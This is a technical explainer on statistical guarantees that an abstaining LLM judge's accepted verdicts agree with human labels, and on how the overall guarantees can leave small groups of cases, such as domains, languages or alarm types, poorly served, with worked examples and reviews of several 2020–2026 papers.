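# Agreement guarantees for AI judges, group by group: domains, languages and task types

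## What an abstaining judge's agreement guarantee promises

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates text, usually text written by other models. Developers show it two answers to the same question and ask which is better, or show it one answer and ask whether it is correct. They use the verdicts to rank models and build training data. LLM judges are cheaper than human annotators, for whom comparing a million pairs of answers would be impractical. But the judges make mistakes, often with high confidence.

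An *abstaining judge* attaches a confidence score to each verdict and withholds the verdict when the score falls below a threshold. The verdicts it gives are its *accepted judgments*, and the share of cases it decides is its *acceptance rate* (most papers write "coverage"). Whoever runs the judge sets the threshold using a few hundred human-labelled cases, the *calibration set*, so that accepted judgments match human labels at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Statistical theory can turn that chosen rate into a proven one, called an agreement guarantee.

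The guaranteed agreement rate is an average over all the cases the judge is given. A judge that matches people 90% of the time overall may do much worse on medical questions, in a less common language or on one type of task, and still meet the guarantee. Several newer methods therefore try to guarantee a rate for each group of cases separately.

### The judge, its score and the human label

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) is the standard reference for the plain guarantee. A case x is a question with two answers. The judge f returns a preference f(x), and a confidence measure c gives a number c(x) between 0 and 1. The judge accepts the case and gives its verdict only if c(x) is at least the threshold λ. The human label y is the annotator's preference, or the majority preference if there is more than one annotator. A *disagreement* is an accepted case on which f(x) and y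 differ.

The guarantee concerns agreement with people, so it is only as good as their labels. Some datasets have several annotators per case, but ChatArena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, has only one, so agreement there means agreement with the one person who labeled the case. Jung and colleagues collected three to five further labels for each of 600 ChatArena cases. The majority's share of the votes averaged 0.90 on the cases their judges accepted and 0.82 on the cases where the judges abstained, so the judges tended to abstain where people also disagreed more.

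The guarantee holds with any confidence score, but a poor score means fewer accepted judgments. If the score doesn't separate good verdicts from bad ones, the judge has to abstain on both. The obvious score is the probability that the model assigns to its own verdict, but this is too high. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction following, the gap between confidence and actual agreement averaged about 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues replaced this score with Simulated Annotators, which prompts the model five times, each time with a handful of one annotator's past preferences as examples, and averages the resulting probabilities. This cut the gap to about 10 points.

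### From labels to a threshold

The user picks two numbers. The *target disagreement* α is the largest disagreement rate she will tolerate among accepted judgments. The *failure probability* δ is the largest chance she will tolerate that the calibration labels are unrepresentative and the bound does not hold.

1. Fix a list of thresholds, from strict (0.999, for instance) to loose.
2. At the current threshold, count the calibration cases with confidence at or above it, n, and the disagreements among them, k.
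3. Compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate at that threshold.
4. If the bound is at most α, move to the next looser threshold. If it is above α, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

The bound in the third step is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. The count k behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is the true disagreement rate. The bound is the largest rate R under which a count as low as k would still turn up with probability at least δ:

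R⁺ = the largest R such that P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

If the true rate were above R⁺, the probability of observing a count this low or lower would be below δ. The bound is exact in that it uses the binomial distribution rather than a large-sample approximation.

Some invented numbers show how the search behaves. Take 500 calibration labels, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10.

| Threshold | Accepted cases (n) | Disagreements (k) | Observed rate | Upper bound |
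|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| 0.80 | 380 | 38 | 10.0% | 12.3% |

The search accepts thresholds of 0.95 and 0.90 but rejects 0.85. At 0.85, the observed disagreement rate is 8.3% (25 of 300), which is below the 10% target, but with 300 labels the true rate could still be slightly above 10%. The deployed judge therefore uses a threshold of 0.90.

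Each threshold can be tested at the full δ, with no correction for testing many of them. Jung and colleagues cite Bauer's 1991 work on multiple testing in clinical trials for this. A threshold is bad if its true disagreement rate exceeds α. The search can end on a bad threshold only if it passes the first bad one in the list. That requires the upper bound for that threshold to fall below its true rate, which happens with probability at most δ. The search therefore ends on a bad threshold with probability at most δ, however many thresholds it tests.

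The order in which thresholds are tested has to be fixed before anyone looks at the labels. The guarantee doesn't require agreement to rise steadily with confidence. If the score ranks cases badly, the search reaches a failing threshold early and the judge accepts few cases. The judge is then less useful, but the guarantee still holds.

There is a floor under all this. Suppose the accepted calibration cases contain no disagreement at all. Then P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ 0) is (1 − R)ⁿ, and the bound is at most α exactly when

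(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

For α = 0.10, the smallest such n is 29 at δ = 0.05, because 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, and 22 at δ = 0.10. At δ = 0.05, one disagreement raises it to 46 and two raise it to 61. The search therefore cannot usefully begin at 0.999 unless at least the required number of calibration cases score that high. With only three cases above the first threshold, the bound fails whatever their labels are, and if the rule is read literally, the judge abstains on everything. Anyone running the procedure should pick the starting threshold from the confidence scores alone, so that enough cases lie above it.

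### What the experiments found

Jung and colleagues ran the method with a cascade of three judges. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, goes first, and the cases on which it abstains pass to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if that abstains too, to GPT-4-turbo. They calibrated a separate threshold for each model on the cases that the earlier models left over, using a third of δ. They used 500 calibration labels and δ = 0.10, and repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases. They counted a run as a success if agreement on the test cases reached the target, which was 90% on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries, and 85% on ChatArena.

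| Method | TL;DR: acceptance rate | TL;DR: runs that met 90% | ChatArena: acceptance rate | ChatArena: runs that met 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, no abstention | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, stated confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, observed rate with no upper bound | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

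The theory requires the target to be met in at least 90% of runs, and the cascade meets that requirement. The third row shows what happens if one loosens the threshold until the observed disagreement rate reaches the target, leaving no margin for sampling error: the target is met on new cases only about half the time. The margin does not seem to have reduced acceptance much, though the comparison is not quite equivalent because the last row uses three judges and the others use one. On ChatArena, GPT-4-turbo made only 17.5% of the accepted judgments.

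In a later re-test, *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with newer judges and got less consistent results. They again used 500 labels and δ = 0.10, with an 85% target on every dataset. In the better of their two cascades, which ends with GPT-OSS-120B, 90.8% of runs succeeded on AlpacaEval, 90.2% on Chatbot Arena, 73.6% on TL;DR and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They attribute the failures to confidence scores that do not rise with agreement, and they train a small neural network to rank cases better. This raised the success rate on HH-RLHF to 51.6%, still far short of 90%. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which extends the guarantee from pairs to several candidate answers, also requires agreement to rise steadily with confidence for calibration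 to be valid.

The stopping argument above suggests a different diagnosis. A badly ordered score should make the judge abstain more, but it should not make it miss the target in more than a δ share of calibration sets. With the model's own probability as the score, the cascade tested by Jin and colleagues accepted 58.6% of HH-RLHF cases and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. A correct test at δ = 0.10 cannot fail that often on random splits of a single pool of data. Some of the misses may be due to noise in the test cases, since a judge whose true rate is just inside the target will often land just outside it on a finite sample. More likely, the calibration and test cases differed systematically, or the search departed from the fixed order. Either way, the 1 − δ guarantee requires carrying out the procedure exactly, on data of the right kind, and a published success rate of 91% on one dataset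 does not transfer to the next.

### A promise for this calibration set or for the average one

The probability in *Trust or Escalate*'s guarantee comes from the random draw of calibration labels. If a user draws 500 labels and runs the search, then with probability at least 1 − δ the judge's true disagreement rate at the resulting threshold is at most α. She has only one calibration set, so she can be confident at level 1 − δ that her threshold meets this bound. If it doesn't, the guarantee doesn't limit how far the disagreement rate exceeds α.

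Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, offer a looser promise in exchange for more accepted judgments. Their judge compares each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and averages the two probabilities, so that a habit of preferring whichever answer comes first cancels out. The closer that average is to one half, the higher the uncertainty score. The threshold then follows from a budget. Let S be 1 if the judge accepts calibration case i and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 if its verdict differs from the human label. The rule takes the loosest threshold for which

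Σ Sᵢ (Eᵢ − α) ≤ −1

At α = 0.10, each accepted agreement adds 0.10 to a running total, each accepted disagreement subtracts 0.90, and the total must be at least 1. With n accepted cases and k disagreements among them, this condition is equivalent to (k + 1)/n ≤ α. The observed disagreement rate, with one extra disagreement counted, must therefore be at most α.

This test is much easier to pass. With no disagreements, it needs 10 accepted labels at α = 0.10, while the Clopper–Pearson rule needs 22 or 29. In the invented example above, the threshold of 0.85 now passes, since 26/300 is 8.7%, and 0.80 just fails at 39/380, or 10.3%. The judge now accepts 300 calibration cases instead of 200.

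In return, the *SCOPE* theorem has no δ. It bounds the disagreement rate on average over calibration sets, meaning that the expected number of accepted disagreements divided by the expected number of accepted judgments is at most α. Badshah and colleagues tested the rule on three benchmarks with four judges, using 1,000 random splits each. At α = 0.10, the average disagreement rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all twelve combinations, while acceptance rates varied widely by benchmark. With averages that close to the limit, many single splits must have exceeded it, perhaps nearly half if the scatter is roughly symmetric. The guarantee is about the average user. A user could easily take it as a statement about her own deployment after reading the lay summary of *SCOPE* at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, which says the method keeps the error rate "within the user's chosen budget".

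Even the average version of the guarantee needs a qualification. The proof in the February 2026 preprint assumes that the new case played the same part in choosing the threshold as each of the n calibration cases, but it played none. There is a standard way around this for losses that only fall as the threshold tightens. The accept-or-abstain loss can also rise, because tightening the threshold throws out agreements as well as disagreements. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyzes this loss for a rule without the surplus of one and finds that the guaranteed agreement drops below 1 − α by an amount that grows with how many places the threshold can move in the confidence ranking when one case is removed from the data.

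The surplus of one does not remove the problem. Suppose the confidence score is pure noise and the judge disagrees with people 20% of the time. In about one calibration set in nine, the ten most confident cases are all agreements (0.8¹⁰ is 0.107), so the budget reaches its surplus and the judge starts accepting. The disagreement rate among the judgments it then accepts averages 20%, twice the target. With a score that ranks cases sensibly, the extra term should be small, as Angelopoulos expects, and the measured rates of 9.7% to 9.9% fit that. This is less certain for a weak judge with few labels.

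In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the same group (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) returns to a guarantee with a δ, for factual questions judged "correct" or "incorrect". An unsure judge searches the web and tries again under a second threshold, abstaining only if it is still unsure. The paper uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, as *Trust or Escalate* does, but its proof covers a threshold pair fixed in advance, while the method picks the best pair from a large grid. The best of thousands of pairs probably looks good partly by luck, so the paper also reports a conservative variant that divides δ by the number of pairs.

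### Why the promise is an average

These guarantees all assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues assume independent draws from one distribution. SCOPE needs the slightly weaker condition of *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the new case in among the calibration cases would not change any probability. A mild violation may do no harm. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on ChatArena comparisons between some models and tested on comparisons between others, 91.0% of runs still met the 85% target, at an acceptance rate of 55.4%. The questions still came from the same site, however, and a judge calibrated on English summaries has no guarantee for French ones.

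"The same source" includes the same mixture of cases, and here the average comes in. Sort the accepted judgments into groups that do not overlap, by domain, say. Let w be a group's share of the accepted judgments and d the disagreement rate within it. Every accepted disagreement falls into exactly one group, so the overall rate D is

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_G d_G

The calibration bounds D, the overall disagreement rate on accepted judgments, but not the separate terms that add up to it. Suppose three groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the accepted judgments, and the judge disagrees with people on 7%, 12% and 40% of them. The total is 5.6% + 1.8% + 2.0% = 9.4%, which passes a 10% target. Out of 1,000 accepted judgments, 94 disagree with people, and 20 of those are among the 50 judgments in the smallest group. The certificate is still valid, even though 40% disagreement is not much better than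 tossing a coin for a judge that picks one of two answers.

How bad can a group get? No term in the sum is negative, so a single term wd can be at most D, which is at most α. Therefore

d ≤ α / w

and this is the only limit that the overall guarantee sets for a group. With α = 0.10, a group with 15% of the accepted judgments can have a disagreement rate of up to 67%. Even the group with 80% has a limit of 12.5%, so the guarantee does not hold the majority to the target either. Once w is at or below α the limit reaches 100% and says nothing. A group with 5% of the accepted judgments can be wrong every single time, provided that the other 95% have a disagreement rate of no more than about 5.3%.

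The cascade in *Trust or Escalate* uses the same identity to reason from the groups to the whole. Its groups are the cases that each of the three models decided. The calibration bounds each model's disagreement rate by α, and a weighted average can never exceed its largest term, so the cascade as a whole meets α too. The reverse inference, from the whole to the groups, is invalid, though users are tempted to make it when they read "90% agreement" and apply it to their own cases.

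Each group's weight is its share of accepted judgments, not of traffic, so it depends on the threshold. Suppose a group makes up 10% of all cases, and the judge accepts 30% of that group and 70% of everything else. The group's share of accepted judgments is then 3/66, or 4.5%, which is too small for the guarantee to constrain the judge's agreement on it. The weights can also drift after calibration. If the smallest group in the example above doubles to 10% of accepted judgments, at the expense of the largest, the total rises to 11.05%. The judge then misses the target, even though it performs as well on every group as before.

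The pooled search can also miss a small group with a high disagreement rate. At the acceptance rate on TL;DR, 500 calibration labels leave about 280 accepted cases, and a group that makes up 5% of those has 14. A 40% disagreement rate in that group would mean five or six disagreements. Sorting the labels by group would reveal this, but the pooled search counts only the total. Mondrian calibration, which runs the search separately on each group's labels, would catch it. With only 14 labels, though, the group could never pass, however good the judge, because at α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10 a group needs at least 22 labels to pass, even if all of them are agreements.

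## One guarantee for all judgments: the case for it and where it fails

The overall guarantee does little to protect small groups, but many users should still choose it. Some decisions depend only on the average, and under one condition a single threshold protects every group too.

### When the decision is an average

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two models, A or B, people prefer over all the traffic her product receives. An abstaining judge compares their answers, and she counts how often A wins. Each accepted judgment that disagrees with the human label moves the count by one case, and the rest leave it where people would have put it. So on the accepted cases

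|judge's win rate for A − human win rate for A| ≤ disagreement rate ≤ α

If A wins 62% of the accepted judgments and α is 0.10, people would have given A at least 52% of them, whichever groups the disagreements come from. A 40% disagreement rate on legal questions matters to a lawyer, but the developer is shipping one model to everyone, and a separate guarantee for legal questions would not change her choice.

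The bound covers only the cases the judge accepts. If the acceptance rate is 60%, the same result is compatible with people preferring A on anything from 31% to 83% of all traffic, because the other 40% could go either way. To settle the matter, she needs human labels on a sample of the abstentions, even under a group-by-group guarantee.

Pooling also reduces the number of labels needed. In the invented example with 500 calibration labels, the judge accepted 200 cases at a threshold of 0.90, with 12 disagreements, and passed a 10% target. Splitting those labels among five equal groups on which the judge performs identically leaves each group with 40 accepted cases and two or three disagreements. Even with two, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is nearly 13%, which misses the target. A stricter threshold of 0.95 leaves 12 cases per group, and even if the judge agrees on all 12, the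 bound is 17.5%. The judge would typically abstain on every case, even though it performs as well in each group as it did in the pooled data.

A single threshold also accepts the most cases when the confidence score is *calibrated*, meaning that verdicts with confidence s match the human label at rate s. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, prove a general version of this for binary decisions. Among all rules that use such a score to accept a given share of cases, the rule that accepts the highest scores first, breaking ties at random if necessary, has the highest rate of correct acceptances. This is because any other rule rejects some case while accepting one with a lower score, and swapping the two raises expected agreement without changing the acceptance rate.

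### When one threshold protects every group

Calibration over all traffic is not enough to protect a group, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another. The condition that does protect groups is *within-group calibration*. For every group g and every confidence level s that occurs in it,

P(f(x) = y | c(x) = s, g) = s

In words, a confidence of 0.9 means 90% agreement on medical questions, on poems and in Finnish alike.

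Now fix a group g and a threshold λ. Agreement on the group's accepted cases is the average of the agreement rates at the confidence levels of those cases. By assumption the rate at confidence s is s itself, so agreement is simply the average confidence of the accepted cases, and all of those confidences are at least λ:

agreement in g = E[c | c ≥ λ, g] ≥ λ

Disagreement in g is therefore at most 1 − λ. The same argument covers every group for which the condition holds, including overlapping groups. The proof doesn't depend on the group's size or its share of traffic, so the bound still holds if the mix of cases changes. The judge also doesn't need to be told which group a case belongs to.

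The proof requires only that agreement at confidence s be at least s, so only overconfidence weakens the guarantee. If confidence overstates agreement by ε on average over a group's accepted cases, the bound on disagreement becomes 1 − λ + ε. The condition looks demanding for LLM judges, since even the improved confidence score that Jung and colleagues built was about 10 points away from actual agreement on AlpacaEval. If some group had a gap of that size, all of it overconfidence, a threshold of 0.90 would guarantee only 80% agreement there.

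*On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (2023) notes that within-group calibration also implies *within-group monotonicity*, meaning that in each group a higher score never goes with a lower chance of a positive outcome. A stricter threshold therefore can never reduce agreement in any group. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) has a parallel theorem for numerical predictions. If the model's internal representation of a case contains everything that group membership would reveal about the target, the mean squared error falls in every subgroup as the model abstains more.

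The proof protects every group at the target α only if the threshold λ is 1 − α, but the pooled search loosens the threshold until the *average* disagreement reaches the target, which can happen well below 1 − α. Suppose the target is 10%, the scores are perfectly calibrated in each of two groups, and the search settles on a threshold of 0.80. One group supplies 80% of the accepted judgments with an average confidence of 0.92, and the other supplies 20% with an average of 0.82. Disagreement is then 8% in the larger group and 18% in the smaller one, which averages to exactly 10% overall. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would hold both groups to 10%, but it would reject every case between 0.80 and 0.90. Benger and Ligett stress the general point that even when the score equals the true probability, one threshold usually leaves groups with different success rates among the accepted cases.

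### What a stricter threshold does to the weakest group

In the best-known test, real confidence scores did not behave this well. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained ordinary image and text classifiers on five datasets and let them abstain below a confidence threshold. They defined each group by a correct label and an attribute that tends to occur with certain labels in the training data. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, blond hair is correlated with being a woman, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.

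| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Weakest group's accuracy as the model abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Blond or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Fluid around the lung | Presence of a support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
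| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence follows from the other | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, so abstention would have looked successful each time to anyone who checked only the average. Even on MultiNLI, the mildest case, the gap between groups widened. When the model went from answering every example to answering half of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the weakest group and from 77% to 95% for the next weakest.

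Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence with a sign attached: positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. Confidence here runs from zero (a coin toss) upward. At threshold τ the model abstains on every case with a margin between −τ and τ. The cases with margins above τ are its correct predictions, and those below −τ are its errors. If F is the cumulative distribution of margins in a group, accuracy on the accepted cases is

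A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

Raising τ removes the middle of the margin distribution and keeps the two tails, so its effect on accuracy depends on which tail shrinks faster. Suppose three groups have normally distributed margins with standard deviation 1 and differ only in their means.

| Group | Mean margin | Accuracy, no abstention | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Acceptance rate at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
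| Strong | 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Weak | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| Failing | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstention helps the strong group more than the weak one, widening the gap between them from 24 points to 27. In the failing group, the correct predictions are in the thinner tail, so raising the threshold removes a larger fraction of them than of the errors. In a nine-to-one mix of the strong and failing groups, overall disagreement at τ = 1 is 8.6%, which meets a 10% target, but disagreement in the failing group is 68%, up from 60% without abstention.

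The general result covers margin distributions that are symmetric and *left-log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of F is concave to the left of the mean. Normal and uniform distributions are examples. Under these conditions, a group's accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it is at least 50% without abstention, and falls steadily otherwise. That matches CelebA, where the weakest group started below 50%. The theorem does not cover Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where the weakest groups started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors. Those groups' accuracy first rose and then fell.

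Jones and colleagues tested whether any form of abstention would leave a weak group behind by comparing each model with a *group-agnostic reference*. At each threshold, the reference keeps as many correct and as many incorrect predictions as the model does, but picks them at random from the model's original correct and incorrect predictions, ignoring group. This multiplies every group's odds of being correct by the same factor. In the nine-to-one mixture above, the factor is about 2.7, and the failing group would reach 65% accuracy instead of 32%. The real models fell well short of their references on the weakest groups. Jones and colleagues also prove that the shortfall occurs at every threshold if the weakest group's margins are a shifted copy of everyone else's and the distribution is log-concave (the same condition, applied to the density).

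These models were not calibrated within groups, in the sense used in the earlier proof. A classifier choosing between two labels always assigns its choice a probability of at least 50%, so a group with accuracy below 50% cannot be calibrated. If a group were calibrated, a stricter threshold could not lower its accuracy.

Unlike the domains and languages a judge works in, the groups in this study are defined partly by the correct answer. Even a classifier that is well calibrated for men and for women separately will do poorly on blond men, because blond hair is rare among men and the sensible guess for an unclear photograph of a man is "not blond". The equivalent group for a judge would be something like "cases where people preferred the shorter answer". A judge biased toward long answers would fail there, often confidently, but nobody can sort a new case into that group until a person has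 labelled it.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026), a follow-up, supports this reading, though it also concerns images. It tests three pretrained models that match images to text descriptions, without further training, and sets one threshold to accept about 80% of cases. The confidence score is the gap between the two highest class scores. On Waterbirds, where the groups include the label, error in the worst group was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of six combinations of model and prompt. For OpenAI's CLIP, it was 28.1% against a reference of 22.7%. On NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, the groups were the contexts alone, and error in the worst group was never clearly above the reference. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this uncontrolled comparison is only suggestive.

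The acceptance rate for the least-accepted group was 13 to 22 points below the overall rate on Waterbirds and 6 to 10 points below it on NICO++. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the accuracy gaps in selective classification to uncertainty that concentrates in under-represented groups. But when a judge is rightly unsure about a group, it abstains, so its users get fewer verdicts without those verdicts being worse. The guarantee fails when the judge makes confident errors.

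Changing the confidence score is not a reliable fix. When Sahoo and colleagues used only the highest class score, the acceptance gap on Waterbirds shrank to between 4 and 6 points, but overall error rose by about 2 points. On NICO++, the same change raised error by about 4 points overall and by 5.4 to 6.6 points in the worst context.

Jones and colleagues had more success with retraining. They used group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently worst. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, and stricter thresholds improved the weakest group too, at roughly the pace of the reference. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels during training, and most people who run an LLM judge did not train it. They can still measure each group's agreement without abstention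 and treat a large gap as a warning that a common threshold will probably widen it.

### A certificate that held while one group missed the target

None of those experiments involved a certificate. The nearest published case that did comes from intensive care and does not involve AI judges. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) used a model that reads heart and pulse signals to decide whether a monitor's alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, is genuine. Experts had determined whether each of the 5,037 alarms was genuine, and 71% were false. The system keeps each alarm, silences it or defers to a person.

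The guarantee has the same form as an abstaining judge's, with silenced alarms in place of accepted judgments and silenced genuine alarms in place of disagreements. With 95% confidence, at most a chosen share of the silenced alarms were genuine. The guarantee uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, corrected for the number of thresholds tried.

About 6% of the evaluated alarms had no usable pulse or blood-pressure signal. Syed and Yasaei kept the certified policy fixed and counted the genuine alarms it silenced across three runs of the experiment with different random seeds.

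| Target | Pulse signal missing | All signals present | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 of 213 (7.5%) | 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) | 2.6 |
| 10% | 53 of 453 (11.7%) | 684 of 9,777 (7.0%) | 1.7 |

The overall rate met the target in every repetition, but the group without a pulse signal missed the 5% target in two of three repetitions and the 10% target in all three. At the 5% target, that group accounted for about 3.4% of the silenced alarms, too few for the overall certificate to constrain the group's rate.

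The counts are small, and they provide less evidence than they appear to because the same 300 or so alarms recur in each repetition. In the worst repetition at the 5% target, the interval for the group's rate ran from 3.8% to 18.1%. The ratio of 2.6 is therefore rough, although the group did worse in all six comparisons. Unlike blond men, this group can be identified in advance, so the problem also affects groups that are not defined by the correct answer.

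The model's probabilities were further from the truth in this group too, with an average calibration error of 0.147 against 0.082 for alarms with all signals. Small samples inflate that measure, so the real difference may be narrower, but it points to the failure expected from the proof. Syed and Yasaei had also trained a separate score for how complete and clean the signals were. It was lower for alarms with missing signals, as intended, but requiring a minimum score before silencing an alarm did not improve the certified results. They judge the group too small to certify separately and instead propose never silencing its alarms, which adds little burden for a group of this size. The equivalent for an AI judge would be to send a person every case from a small group where its judgments are known to be unreliable.

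### When the mix of cases changes

A change in the mix of groups can push the overall disagreement rate past the target, which matters even to a user who cares only about the average. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single threshold for language models answering multiple-choice questions exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials after the mix changed.

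The natural fix is to reweight the calibration labels to match the current mix of cases. If coding questions were 20% of the calibration set and are 60% of this month's traffic, each coding label gets a weight of 3 and every other label a weight of 0.5. This requires no new human verdicts, only sorting cases by type, which is much easier than judging them. But the weights are only right if the current proportions are, and users have to estimate those from samples.

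*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) builds the uncertainty about proportions into the guarantee. Its method, confidence-set weighted conformal prediction, handles judges that mark an answer correct or incorrect. It returns a set of labels ("correct", "incorrect" or both) rather than a verdict or an abstention, though a set with both labels amounts to an abstention. The guarantee is on set coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label.

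The underlying test works one label at a time. A score S measures how badly a label fits the judge's output on a case. For a new case x and a candidate label y, the method computes

π(y) = [v(x) + Σ v(xᵢ)·1{S(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≥ S(x, y)}] / [v(x) + Σ v(xᵢ)]

and keeps y if π(y) is greater than α. The sums run over the calibration cases, and v is the weight of a case's group, its share of the new traffic divided by its share of the old. A label drops out only if it fits worse than nearly all of the reweighted calibration cases. With the true weights, and if nothing but the group shares has changed, this gives set coverage of at least 1 − α.

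CS-WCP then allows for not knowing the weights:

1. Count the groups in an unlabelled sample of old traffic and another of new traffic, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for every share. The chance that any of the intervals misses is at most δ_w.
2. Turn the intervals into a range for each group's weight. The smallest possible weight is the low end for new traffic divided by the high end for old traffic, and the largest is the reverse.
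3. Keep a label if *any* combination of weights within those ranges would keep it.

The third step requires testing only one combination of weights, with the largest weight for groups that favour keeping the label and the smallest for the rest. This is enough because the condition π(y) > α is linear in the weights once the denominator is cleared.

The range of possible weights for a group can be wide. In 288 of the paper's tests, there were 120 old and 120 new unlabelled cases. If 24 of the old cases and 72 of the new ones belong to a group, the best estimate of its weight is 3. Ordinary 95% intervals for the two shares run from about 13% to 28% and from about 51% to 69%, so the weight could be anything from 1.8 to 5.2. CS-WCP's own intervals are wider still, because it splits one error budget among all the groups.

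The theorem promises set coverage of at least

1 − α − δ_w − τ − κ

The last two terms, τ and κ, are penalties for changes other than shifts in group shares. Both use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. τ is the distance between the new inputs and the reweighted old ones, and it is positive if, for example, the coding questions have become harder as well as more common. κ is the average distance between the old and new label distributions for the same input, and it would grow if the standard for a correct answer had changed. Both are zero if only the mix of groups has shifted, but it can't be confirmed from unlabelled data that they are small. Shihab and Afrin also prove that a method with no restriction on κ must return at least 2(1 − α) labels on average, or 1.8 of a possible 2 at α = 0.10.

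The tests of the method used eight small open models as judges. In 336 constructed shifts, the groups were known and only their shares changed, for example from 60/20/20 to 20/60/20. Another 336 natural shifts moved a judge from one task to another, such as from arithmetic problems to reading comprehension. For these, clustering the text produced three groups. Most of the true labels came from automatic checks, not human annotators. A shift counted as a failure if set coverage on the test cases was below 90%.

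| Method | Constructed: coverage | Mean set size | Failures | Natural: coverage | Mean set size | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting, α = 0.10 | 95.4% | 1.65 | 44 | 88.2% | 1.61 | 128 |
| No reweighting, α = 0.075 | 97.1% | 1.74 | 16 | 89.8% | 1.65 | 110 |
| No reweighting, α = 0.02 | 99.1% | 1.86 | 1 | 97.1% | 1.88 | 31 |
| Estimated shares taken at face value, α = 0.10 | 96.4% | 1.70 | 28 | 95.1% | 1.84 | 59 |
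| CS-WCP, α = 0.10 | 97.3% | 1.74 | 13 | 96.2% | 1.87 | 48 |

At the same α, CS-WCP fails least often, largely because it usually returns both labels. It gave a single label on only 25.6% of the constructed cases, and so both on about 74%. On natural shifts, its mean set size of 1.87 implies both labels in about 87% of cases. A rule that ignored the judge, returning both labels 96.2% of the time and nothing otherwise, would match CS-WCP's coverage on those shifts with a mean size of 1.92.

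A stricter α with no reweighting does about as well. It has 16 failures against the reweighting method's 13 on the constructed shifts, at equal size, and 31 against 48 on the natural ones, at nearly equal size. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge the first comparison and say the method is valuable because its caution follows from a stated error budget. That is a fair defence, since a user without labels from the new traffic would not know to choose an α of 0.02.

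Set coverage is also the wrong measure for anyone who wants verdicts. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so all the errors fall on sets with a single label (or on empty sets, which seem to be rare). On the natural shifts, 3.8% of all sets missed the true label and only about 13% had one label, so nearly 30% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. The same arithmetic gives about 10.5% on the constructed shifts, and both error rates are compatible with a certificate of 90% set coverage.

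Some of the natural shifts, from one task to another, also broke the assumption behind reweighting that only the proportions of the groups change. Using labelled samples from both sides of each shift, Shihab and Afrin found a detectable change in the judge's rate of correct answers within groups in 71 of 336 natural shifts and in none of the constructed ones. In the worst case, they showed that τ + κ was at least 0.074, which lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to under 83%.

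Even perfect reweighting would restore the average for only one new mix of groups, and a group with 40% disagreement would still have 40% disagreement. A user who expects the mix to keep changing may want a threshold that meets the target for any mix. Such a threshold must meet the target in every group, because a mix could consist of a single group. Conversely, a threshold that meets the target in every group meets it for any mix, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The calibration labels therefore have to show that the threshold meets the target in each group.

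## A separate certificate for each group

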